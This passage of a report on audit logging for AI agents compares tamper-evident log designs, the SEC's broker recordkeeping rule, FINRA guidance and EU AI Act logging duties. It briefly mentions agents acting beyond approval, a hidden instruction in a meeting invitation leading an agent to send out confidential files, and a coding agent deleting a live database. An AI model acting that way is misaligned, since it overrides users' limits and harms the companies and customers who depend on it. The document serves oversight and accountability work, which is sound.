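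This comparison also has limits. The tasks were short coding jobs of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever runs the separate recorder is honest. The model provider's records can be used to check part of the recorder's log. The researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the log exactly. A company may therefore already have an independent check through its model provider, if the provider keeps the calls and will release them.

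Other systems also record what many agents do. A bank lists their payments, and a mail server lists their emails. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails, but the mail server shows four. The auditor can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. Comparing the two records still shows the auditor a discrepancy to explain, which the signed log alone would not have revealed.

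One unapproved email is enough to disprove the company's claim about March. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would have captured every email, such as the log of a mail server the agent can't bypass, and has to match each message in it to an approval. When a vendor calls its logs "tamper-proof", Zhao advises buyers to ask which record the agent does not write.

### What an auditor needs besides integrity

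*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) sets out five conditions for a defensible audit, and protection against tampering is only one of them.

| Condition | What the auditor has to establish | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | It lists a refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | What led up to the action | It omits that a check blocked an earlier version of the email |
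| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed a stated rule | The rule requires approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused the action | It names the agent that made the call but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has changed the record | An administrator can edit entries unnoticed |

They also proved a small but useful result about the third condition. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a log with no approval field can't show whether a person approved an action, even if it holds a million perfectly protected entries.

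Designers can easily specify a tamper-evident log that leaves out important details. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft requires tamper-evident records, but its seven minimum fields include only the action requested, not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum would show that the agent had sent an email, but not to whom.

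Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
- **Level 1:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures cover the entries, singly or in batches.

The scale is useful for comparing products, but its top level requires too little. A company that signs its log with its own key reaches that level and can still rewrite the whole log. If the log's owner isn't trusted, an unsigned hash chain whose latest hash is sent to a customer every day is better evidence than a signed chain that no outsider has seen.

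*Auditable Agents* also reports that checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records adds "only 8.3 ms median overhead". The figure comes from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which timed 1,000 calls on a local installation of a system that checks tool calls before they run and signs a record of each decision. The 8.3 milliseconds cover intercepting the call, sending it to the checking service and back, scanning its contents and applying the policy, so they mostly reflect the delay from enforcement. Agent Flight Recorder's 0.05 milliseconds is a better guide to the delay from logging, although the two teams used different equipment. Both delays are tiny compared with the one to thirty seconds that Yuan and colleagues give for a typical model response.

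*AEGIS* shares two of its three authors with *Auditable Agents*, which acknowledges that all of its evidence comes from its authors' own tools. Nobody has yet fully audited a deployed agent against all five conditions.

### Disputes among several agents

When agents from different companies work together, each company has a reason to blame the others, and none is an obvious choice to keep the log. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a shared record for this situation, designed with factories and warehouses in mind. Each agent signs every message it sends and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. At intervals, a recorder seals the messages in a Merkle tree, and the machine's maker, the software supplier, the factory, the insurer and the regulator each keep a copy of the root.

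Because each message lists the earlier messages that led to it, an investigator can trace an accident backwards without guessing which message influenced which. For example, if a robot arm moves because a planning agent told it to, the arm's own signed message lists the planner's instruction as the reason.

Du and Chen tested the log by inserting forged messages to frame an innocent party. This succeeded in all 450 attempts with an unsigned copy of the log. With the signed log, the forgeries failed verification and the verdict never changed. Deleting messages did more damage because the analysis can't recover their contents. But other messages cite the missing ones, so the analysis can detect that they are gone and identify who wrote them. It then reports a wider range of possible responsibility instead of clearing anyone.

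Audita also calculates each party's share in causing the harm. If two agents each send a command that would have caused the accident alone, an investigator would have to remove both commands to prevent it, so each agent gets a score of one half. A method that identifies only one cause would have to choose between them arbitrarily. Each additional suspect message doubles the computing time, which exceeds one second at about eight messages.

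All of this assumes that investigators can rerun the agents exactly, that nobody has stolen a signing key, and that the agents communicate only through the recorded channel. Exact reruns are rarely possible with models that a provider hosts. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, they could no longer trace part of the responsibility, though the analysis didn't assign it to the wrong parties. The accidents were simulations based on public reports, so Audita remains untested on real machines.

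Even where the assumptions hold, the record is stronger evidence of what caused an incident than of who is to blame. Audita classifies an agent as culpable only if the agent also broke a duty written down beforehand. When Du and Chen changed only those duties and kept the facts of each incident the same, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. Companies that connect their agents would therefore benefit from agreeing on each agent's duties before they discuss log formats.

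### What the log costs to run

Storage is the smallest expense. At 512 bytes per event, an agent that takes 100,000 actions a day produces about 19 GB a year. Keeping the full content of every prompt, file and reply takes more space. Dai and colleagues' separate recorder used 2.78 times as much storage as the records it was checking, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the recorder saved each version. An efficient version would need 1.08 times as much storage as the records.

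Keys take more care because somebody has to create them, keep them away from the agents, replace them when staff leave, and retain the old public keys for as long as anyone might want to check an old entry. Anyone who steals the signing key can write entries that look genuine. If the company encrypts the log and loses the decryption key, it can still prove that an event took place but can no longer read what it was.

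The log also gathers sensitive data in one place. An agent that answers customer emails may put health details, bank numbers and complaints about colleagues in the same log, where an intruder could find them all. Agent Flight Recorder reduces this risk by keeping only hashes and basic facts, such as the time and the tool, in the chain itself. It encrypts the full content separately, with a different key for each event, so an auditor looking into three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The company can also delete encrypted content without breaking the chain, as in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which helps when a person asks it to erase their data.

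Hashing alone doesn't reliably hide data such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and see which result matches the one in the log. Designers avoid this by mixing a secret random value into the data before hashing it.

The largest cost is probably staff time. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing." If nobody recomputes the hashes and compares them with the published ones, a forger runs no risk of being caught, and the log doesn't protect the company. Software can do that comparison every night at almost no cost. It can also match the log against a second record, for which Dai and colleagues needed only 15 to 26 lines of code per log format. People still have to investigate the mismatches and judge whether the actions in an intact log were sensible.

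### When it adds something to a restricted log

The alternative to a tamper-evident log is an ordinary log that the agent can't edit, kept on a system few people can change, with a copy sent to another team as events happen. This protects against an agent that alters its own records and against most intruders. Tamper-evidence adds protection against the people who run the log, so it is worth having only if an outsider has reason to suspect them.

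Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders 10,000 parts from a supplier's sales agent, and the company later insists that the order was for 1,000. Each side has money at stake and a log run by its own administrators. If the two companies had swapped their latest log hashes every evening, neither could have changed its record of the order after that day without detection. If the purchasing agent had also signed the order, the supplier could prove the quantity without relying on either log. Swapping hashes by email costs almost nothing, and the companies wouldn't need a blockchain or a special product.

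Tamper-evidence adds little when an independent party already holds the decisive record, as the police website did for the false tip in Philadelphia. The protected log also has to contain the disputed fact. If the purchasing agent can place orders by phone or through a website that the recorder doesn't cover, even the most secure log won't show those orders. The outsider also has to receive the hash before the dispute begins, because a hash published later only confirms what the log contained when the hash was published.

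## US broker records: when the regulator relaxed its immutability rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US stockbrokers and, as an outsider, has reason to doubt their records. For 25 years it required brokers that stored records electronically to use a format nobody could alter. In October 2022 it voted to accept a cheaper alternative. The SEC also published estimates of the change's costs and benefits, so the case gives unusually detailed evidence on what immutable records cost and when they are needed.

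### Why brokers kept two systems

The requirement is in Rule 17a-4, which applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. They must keep many records for three years and some for longer. At the end of 2021 there were 3,508 broker-dealers, and about 95% kept electronic records.

When the SEC set its conditions for electronic storage in 1997, firms mostly used optical disks such as CD-ROMs. The SEC required a "write once, read many" format, in which a computer can save and read a record but can't overwrite or erase it. This protected the originals from a broker who later wanted to change them. The SEC clarified in 2003 that brokers didn't need optical disks, and in 2019 that software alone could provide the protection.

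A broker's working records change all day because every trade alters somebody's holdings and balance. Some brokers therefore ran one system for business and copied its records into a second, write-once system for the regulator. The SEC (2022) acknowledged in its final rule that these copies were static snapshots and harder to retrieve, so brokers generally used the business system even to answer regulators' requests. LPL Financial, a large broker, complained that its write-once system was expensive and served only to comply with the rule.

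SEC staff rarely asked for the write-once copies either, except when they suspected that someone had altered a record. Even an unused copy can deter tampering, because a broker who knows it exists has less reason to alter the live record. The SEC's economic analysis doesn't estimate how much tampering the copies deterred or exposed, so we can't tell from it whether they were worth their cost.

### What the audit trail has to record

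Brokers can now choose between write-once storage and a system that allows changes but can always recreate the original. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, lists what this second kind of system must save for as long as the broker has to keep the record:

- every change to the record and every deletion of any part of it;
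- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it;
- the identity of the individual who did so, "if applicable";
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

Suppose a record shows that a customer bought 1,000 shares, and an employee changes the number to 100 the next day. Write-once storage keeps the first entry unchanged and stores the correction as a separate record. With an audit trail, the current record reads 100, while the trail holds the old number, the time of the change and an identifier for the employee. An examiner can recover the original by starting from the current record and undoing each change.

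The audit trail covers only the final versions of records that the law requires. The SEC's example is the blotter, a broker's daily record of trades and payments. Software may update the blotter with every trade, but the broker needs an audit trail only for the finished daily version. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, had warned that systems can't always reproduce every version of a record, and the SEC removed a phrase that would have required interim versions too.

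This exemption makes sense for a blotter but would be a poor model for an agent's log, which also has to show what led up to each action. A company that copied the SEC's rule could keep a full record of a trade without recording why the agent made it.

The third item on the list, the identity requirement, has a similar gap. One commenter, National Regulatory Services, pointed out that the actor is often an automated process, not a person. The SEC responded by adding "if applicable" to the requirement, but said the trail must include the time of automated actions. A broker could argue that its trail need not name the program that changed a record, although the broad last item might require it. Anyone whose agents edit records should log which agent made each change and who gave it the task.

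### What immutability cost

The SEC estimated the cost of building and running each kind of system.

| System | Cost to build | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once, large broker | $10 million | $1.2 million |
| Audit trail, large broker | $1 million | $120,000 |
| Audit trail, small broker | $100,000 | $12,000 |
| Backup for the audit trail, large broker | $250,000 | $30,000 |
| Backup for the audit trail, small broker | $25,000 | $3,000 |

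These figures are rough. The $10 million estimate for write-once storage comes from trade associations that were lobbying for the change, and the SEC's estimate for an audit trail is exactly a tenth of it. The SEC counts any broker with at least $10 million in assets as large, and 532 of the 854 firms in that group have less than $100 million. A firm with $10 million in assets would not have spent all of it on an archive, so the $10 million figure probably describes the biggest brokers.

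If the estimates are about right, though, a large broker that switched to a new audit-trail system with a backup would recover its money in about 14 months. It would spend $1.25 million at the start and $150,000 a year after that, but would stop paying $1.2 million a year for the write-once system. Recovering the money could take longer because the broker has to keep its old records available until their retention periods end.

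The SEC expected only 100 brokers to build new systems, at a combined cost of $35 million plus $4.2 million a year, including backups. It believed most large firms already had a suitable business system or could adapt one, and most small firms would carry on as before. It didn't expect anyone to build a new write-once system. It gave no total for the industry's savings and said it didn't know how many brokers were running two systems.

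The benefits the SEC claimed for investors are even less certain. Brokers might pass some of the savings on to customers, depending on competition. Examiners would gain more directly, because the amendment also requires brokers to hand over records in a format that a computer can search and sort. But the SEC could have required that format while still requiring write-once storage.

Relaxing the format requirement also left most of the recordkeeping work in place. In the Federal Register (2025), the SEC estimated that each broker spends an average of 254 hours a year preserving records under Rule 17a-4, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

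### What the SEC gave up and what it kept

In 2017 the trade associations asked the SEC to adopt the looser standard of the futures markets regulator, which requires only "appropriate systems and controls" to keep records authentic and reliable. The SEC refused because that standard sets no specific, testable result. Under the audit-trail rule, an examiner can test compliance by picking a changed record and asking the broker for the original.

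The Financial Services Institute, another trade association, objected that even the audit trail would tie brokers to particular technology and make it harder to adopt something better. The SEC replied that it had specified the result and left the method to each firm. The SEC's reply seems right, since a broker can meet the requirement with an ordinary database that saves its change history.

The SEC's main concession was to let a broker's staff change a record, as long as the original survives. Brokers also no longer have to hire an outside party who can download their records for regulators, because an executive of the broker can now take on that duty instead. The SEC had planned to abolish the outside role, but kept it as an option after some commenters argued that it gave regulators an independent way to reach the records.

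The regulator kept the retention periods and the duty to produce records promptly. The system must also check automatically that it is storing records completely and accurately, and the broker needs a backup or another way to reach the records if the main system fails.

The SEC maintains that an audit trail protects records as well as write-once storage does. That is plausible for an ordinary employee, whose changes go into the trail, but less convincing for an administrator who can also edit the trail. The rule doesn't specify a hash chain or require brokers to give hashes to an outsider. But write-once systems have been able to rely on software alone since 2019, so a determined administrator may have been a threat to some of those systems too.

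### FINRA on AI agents

Most brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes rules for its member firms and examines them. Its December 2025 annual oversight report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

FINRA (2025) warned that AI agents may act without a person's approval or go beyond what the user intended. Because agents reason in many steps, their results can be hard to trace, and they may misuse sensitive data. A general-purpose agent may lack the necessary knowledge of the securities business, and one trained towards a badly chosen goal could harm investors. Like other generative AI, agents can also invent facts or show bias.

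FINRA's advice on controlling agents is mostly questions for firms to consider, such as how to monitor which systems an agent reaches, where to put human oversight, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does. Its advice on generative AI in general is more concrete. Monitoring may include storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used and when, and having people check the results. A separate list of good practices includes least privilege for "human and non-human accounts", which would cover agents. None of this advice recommends write-once storage or tamper-evident logs for agents.

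The report states that it creates no requirements, and that firms may consider its contents when they design their own procedures. Greg Ruppert, who runs FINRA's regulatory operations, repeated that disclaimer in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* in January 2026. He described six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore, including ones that write software, look for fraud and execute trades.

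FINRA's position is that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. If an agent executes a trade, the broker needs the same record as if a person had done so. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* goes further than FINRA, concluding that a firm's recordkeeping duties "shift materially" once an AI system can act. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* more accurately describes strong logging as an emerging expectation without a formal rule change. That expectation still matters because brokers must already have a reasonable system of supervision, and an examiner may ask how a firm supervises an agent whose actions it never logged.

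FINRA's interest has continued to grow. It released its next annual report in December 2026, and Almazora (2026) reported in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that the regulator wanted brokers to tighten their controls on AI.

The SEC is considering whether to require fewer records. SIFMA (2025) proposed in October that the SEC narrow which electronic communications brokers must keep, and drop the written promises that cloud storage companies must give regulators. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove a vague test for which communications brokers must keep. The SEC does not appear to have published that proposal by early December.

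The dispute here concerns missing messages rather than altered ones. The law firm Proskauer refers to numerous settlements with investment advisers over "off channel communications", such as business texts that never reached the adviser's archive. AI agents that can act through an unlogged route leave the same gap, which a company should close before paying for a more secure log.

### How far the case carries over to agents

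Brokers have several reasons to protect their records that don't apply to many users of agents. They expect inspections, and *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) describes what SEC examiners plan to look at over the following year. They also know what kind of dispute to expect, such as a customer who denies ordering a losing trade. And a broker can profit from altering a record, for example by changing the time of an order so that a favoured client gets the better price.

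A small software company with a coding agent usually has no examiner asking for its logs, and its staff gain little by falsifying them. The SEC accepts broker records that staff can change, provided the originals survive, so such a company can hardly need stricter storage just because an AI model did the work. A firm whose agents trade, lend or settle claims with other people's money is much more like a broker, whether or not a regulator inspects it.

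The cost estimates apply less well to agent logs. Write-once storage was expensive for brokers because they used it for records that had to keep changing, which forced them to run a second system. An agent's log entries never need to change, since each new action adds a new entry. A company can therefore make the log write-once from the start and search the same copy it protects. The brokers' $10 million is of very little use for estimating what that would cost, and the SEC's decision is weak evidence against write-once agent logs.

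The case is better evidence about the records that agents edit, such as ledgers, orders and customer files. Making those records immutable would leave companies keeping duplicate systems, as the brokers did. A change history preserves the original for investigators and lets the business keep working, provided that the company stores the history, like any other log, where the agent can't edit it.

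## The EU AI Act: logging only for high-risk systems

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bases the duty to keep logs on what an AI system is for, whereas US brokers must keep records because of the business they are in. Systems whose purpose the Act treats as high-risk must automatically log their own operation. Most coding and office agents probably don't need a log under the Act. The high-risk rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

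The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Or its purpose can appear in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement.

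### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

The Act divides duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system and sells it, or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who | Duty | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
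| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs it controls | The same |

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* names three purposes for the logs. They must help people identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has changed substantially since its assessment. They must also help the provider track the system's performance after sale and help the deployer monitor it in use.

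Article 12 lists log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must work out which events to log.

Six months is short compared with the three years that US brokers must keep many of their records. The period can be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can change it. Banks and other financial firms subject to EU governance rules keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

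The words "under their control" leave a gap when a vendor hosts the agent, because the vendor may hold all the logs and the deployer none. A careful deployer would ask for a contract term that gives it a copy of the logs.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. In a guide to the logging rules, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), explains that deployers need to notice serious incidents, tell the provider and interrupt the system. Anthropic's test log of the false police tip would have been of little use for this, since nobody noticed the tip for 72 days.

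### Does the Act imply tamper-evident logs?

None of the three articles mentions tamper-proof storage. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* acknowledges this about Article 12 but argues that the requirement is implied, because logs must hold up as evidence. A regulator may ask a company six months after an event to prove that nobody has edited its log, and the log is worthless as evidence if the company can't. The piece was written by someone who is building a product that signs and chains agents' logs.

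The argument seems too strong. Much of what Article 12 covers is ordinary supervision, and a provider checking whether its product has become less accurate doesn't need cryptographic proof that its own logs are unaltered. An editable log also has some value in a dispute, because an investigator can compare it with emails, the other party's copy or the testimony of staff. And EU lawmakers could have explicitly required unalterable storage, as the SEC did in its rule for brokers.

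The proposed design would not fully satisfy a suspicious regulator. It keeps the signing key from the agent, but a company that holds the key can still rewrite its log unless an outsider already has the latest hash.

AESIA takes a middle position. In its non-binding guide, it asks for records that are accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes, and recommends access controls, redundant servers and a log of who opened the records, when and from where. It also suggests making someone outside the team that develops or administers the system responsible for capturing records. It doesn't call for hash chains or signatures.

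So a company can probably comply with an ordinary log that it protects well. Tamper-evidence is still worth considering for some high-risk systems, because outsiders have reason to doubt the company. For example, if a rejected job applicant suspects discrimination, the employer would gain from changing the scores.

### An agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads job applications and ranks them for a recruiter. The agent's purpose is plainly listed in Annex III, which covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates (Simmons & Simmons, *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk*, 2026).

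The provider is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3) for listed systems that don't materially influence decisions. Cooley, a law firm, gives the example of a system that performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption excludes any system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their suitability is almost certainly profiling. A ranking that determines whose application the recruiter reads first also influences the outcome.

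The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft, having a recruiter make the final choice doesn't affect the system's classification, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status.

The agent therefore needs automatic logs. AESIA works through a similar case, a system that evaluates employees for promotion, and suggests recording:

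- the time of each action and the user who took it;
- each candidate's profile, including education, experience and skills;
- the scores, and any comments by human assessors;
- the final decision and the reason for it;
- any alert that the system favours candidates of one gender or ethnicity.

The guide also recommends logging the model's version and settings. Suppose an update in March makes the agent score career breaks more harshly. If each log entry includes the version, the provider can find every applicant the new version ranked and review those cases, instead of guessing from the dates which applicants were affected.

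AESIA's list suits a system that produces scores, but an agent may also act on them. If this agent can send rejection emails, the log should include those tool calls and any calls that a check blocked.

### An agent that summarises meetings

Article 12 doesn't apply to an agent that summarises meeting recordings if the provider describes it as a note-taking tool. Summarising meetings isn't an Annex III use, and the agent isn't a safety component.

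Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the classification can change even if the software doesn't. If those materials present a system as suitable for almost any task, high-risk uses count as part of its purpose under the European Commission's draft, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service doesn't avoid the high-risk classification if the advertisements show the product sorting CVs.

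A customer can also change the system's purpose. Suppose an employer starts using the summaries to score how much each person contributes, and uses the scores to decide on promotions. Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that the employment category covers managing staff as well as recruiting them. By giving the system a high-risk purpose, the employer may take on the provider's duties, including building in logging. The original vendor then has to supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

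These guidelines are a draft and aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But if the final version keeps the rule on broadly marketed systems, careless marketing could make many general-purpose office agents high-risk.

### Wide access with an ordinary purpose

An agent's access to other systems has no direct effect on its classification. The next table compares four agents that a company might run.

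| Agent | Access | High-risk under the Act? | A plausible bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants | Reads one folder | Yes | Someone unfairly loses a chance at a job |
| Summarises meetings | Reads transcripts | No | A summary contains a mistake |
| Summarises meetings | Reads all email and files, and can send messages | No | A hidden instruction in a meeting invitation makes it send out confidential files |
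| Writes code | Can use production credentials | No | It deletes the live database |

The last row roughly describes what happened to PocketOS. Writing software isn't a listed use, so the Act's logging rules would not have covered PocketOS's agent.

This is partly because of what the Act is meant to protect. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard for logging under the Act, defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. A company that loses its own database has suffered a business loss, which it already has good reason to prevent.

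That limit is sensible for a law about people's rights, but it makes the Act a poor guide to which agents need controls. The company's incentive is also weaker when others bear the loss, as PocketOS's customers did. Schemes that rank agents by blast radius would place the coding agent well above the one that reads a folder of CVs. An organisation that runs both needs to ask what each agent is for and, separately, what it can reach.

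### Why the EU delayed the rules

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the final regulation moved the date back by 16 months. It delayed the rules for systems built into products by 12 months.

According to the amending regulation, the European Union postponed the date mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were not ready on time. Keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs, because companies would have had to build systems without knowing what an assessor would accept.

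This reasoning is convincing for the Act's more technical requirements but weaker for logging, because a company doesn't need a European standard to record which applicants an agent ranked, when, and with which model version. The delay makes applicants wait another 16 months for a duty that would make unfair rankings easier to investigate.

The delay also enlarges an exemption. A system that is already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. A recruitment agent that first goes on sale in November 2027 could thus stay on the market without Article 12 logs for years. Under the original date, it would have needed them from its first day. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

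The exemption may matter less for agents than for other software, because providers update agents often. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change. But a provider that wants to avoid the new duties has a reason to delay improvements, including switching to a safer model.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. However, it lets the Commission limit several duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI built into products if other product laws protect people at least as well.

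Once the rules start, the maximum fine for breaking them will be 15 million euros or 3% of the company's yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is larger, according to Help Net Security. A company with a turnover of a billion euros could therefore be fined up to 30 million. For companies just above the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, the amendment sets the maximum at the smaller of the two amounts, which is 3 million euros for a company with a turnover of 100 million.

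### Two unfinished standards

Two draft standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. Neither was final in the latest published listings.

| Draft | Latest listed stage | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging | Vote on the draft closed on 10 February 2026 | 14 June 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1, the European standard on logging under the Act | Open for national comments since 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |

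If both appear on time, providers will have about six months to apply them before December 2027. That schedule may slip, since the European draft reached the comment stage more than 15 months after its due date of February 2025. Following the European standard also won't give a company a legal presumption of compliance until the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Artificial intelligence* (2025) makes risk the main basis for choosing what to log. It groups the triggers for a log entry under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Triggers would include software errors, suspected attacks, user requests and signs that the model has become biased. The provider has to justify its choice of events and document what the system does if the log runs out of memory. In that case, an agent might stop work or continue without logging,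 much like failing closed or failing open.

The draft requires each organisation to identify its own needs for integrity and confidentiality, and states that logging "can include" checks that nobody has altered the log. It also acknowledges that logging costs money and can slow a system down, and that developers can't fully know what is worth recording until the system is running.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the draft's storage rules. Organisations should keep logs long term only if a law or regulator requires it, and decide who may read, write or delete them. Outsiders who receive logs must be able to store them securely and delete them when no longer needed.

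The CEN draft is more closely tied to the Act. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's operation from the logs to check that the system matched the version the provider put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This would be hard to do for an agent without a record of its tool calls.

If a harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, a rejected applicant might learn a year later, after someone else has taken the job, that the agent had confused two people's CVs. If the provider classes that harm as irreversible, as it arguably should, six months of logs would not be enough.

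### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The applicant-ranking agent's log contains CVs, scores and recruiters' comments. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and people can ask it to erase data about them. The amended text of the AI Act confirms that the Act doesn't override the GDPR. A company that keeps every log entry forever just in case is likely to break the storage rule, even if nobody complains.

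AESIA recommends setting a retention period at the start, then authorising and documenting each deletion. It adds that a company can't destroy records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises their deletion.

The company can erase an applicant's data from an ordinary log by deleting the rows. In a hash chain, a missing entry looks like tampering, and write-once storage blocks deletion until its set period ends. The usual solution is to keep only hashes and basic facts in the chain and store the encrypted personal content elsewhere. To erase the data, the company deletes the encrypted content. If that content is also in backups or write-once storage, the company destroys the decryption key, which makes the remaining copies unreadable. Neither step changes the chain, so it still passes its checks.

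If each event has its own key, as in Agent Flight Recorder, the company has to find every event that involves the applicant and destroy its key. One key per applicant is simpler, because destroying it erases all of that applicant's records. Neither arrangement works well for meetings. If eight people speak in a recording and one asks for erasure, destroying the key removes the record for all eight. The company also has to destroy every copy of the key, including any in backups.

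It isn't settled whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasure. The GDPR doesn't define erasure, but it doesn't apply to anonymous data. Data is anonymous if no one has means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify the person, given the available technology. Well-encrypted data without a key arguably passes that test today. But the encrypted copy may exist for decades, and someone could find a weakness in the encryption or a forgotten copy of the key. A cautious regulator might therefore insist on deleting the encrypted data too.

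The data left in the chain may also be personal data. An entry such as "application 4417, rejected, 3 March 2028, 10:12" contains no name, but anyone who can look up the number in the personnel system can identify the applicant. The company would have to delete the link between the number and the applicant as well, or keep the number out of the chain.

Each law also has an exception that could let the other take priority. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where a legal obligation requires the company to keep the data. The most natural reading is that the GDPR's exception lets a company refuse an erasure request during the six months. After that, the company needs another reason, such as a legal claim that the log would help to decide. Until December 2027, when the AI Act's logging duty begins,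 a company can't use that duty as grounds for refusal.

The amended Act is stricter about data used to look for bias. A provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity to learn whether the agent disadvantages an ethnic group, but the Act allows it to use that information only when strictly necessary. The provider must delete the information once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and may not pass it to others. The information should therefore stay out of any log that the provider can't edit or that it shares with an outside auditor.

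The meeting agent's owner has a weaker case for keeping a detailed log than the employer that ranks applicants does. The AI Act doesn't require a log of the meetings, so the owner can't cite the Act when a participant asks for erasure. The owner needs another reason to keep what people said, such as investigating a leak, and should keep it no longer than that reason requires.

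## Small teams and low-stakes agents: when controls cost more than they save

A two-person company whose agents draft text, sort email and edit code probably has no duty under the SEC's rule for brokers or the EU's AI Act to log what the agents do. The founders can decide for themselves whether to have a policy enforcement layer or an immutable log, and there is a good case that they need neither.

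Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because the effort of following it can far outweigh the losses it prevents. Two founders are well placed to make this comparison because they lose the customer if an agent sends a bad email, and they also spend their own time answering its requests for permission.

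### Permissions the company already has

Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that most companies can ignore prompt injection. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on AI models, and says such attacks aren't a concern in 99% of cases, but gives no count to support the figure. A chatbot with no tools can't do much damage, and a coding agent is safe enough in a sandbox with no access to outside data. Most of the vulnerabilities Schulhoff sees come from mistakes such as loose permissions, which ordinary security practice can fix.

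Many databases already let a developer create a role that can only read certain tables. If the agent logs in with that role, a policy layer that forbids deletion adds very little protection.

However, many services don't offer narrow credentials. NBenkovich, in *How do you give AI agents access without over-permissioning?* (2026), gave the example of Vercel, a hosting service, where a token that lets an agent read logs also lets it change or delete things. Other developers in the discussion replied that the big cloud providers and the database service Supabase do allow fine control. NBenkovich agreed about the clouds but said the problem lies with the services built on top of them. A two-person company is likely to use many of those services. PocketOS lost its database through a similarly broad token.

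The founders can close the gap with a short program that holds the Vercel token and gives the agent one function, "read the logs". This is technically a policy enforcement layer, but it has one rule and takes perhaps an hour to write.

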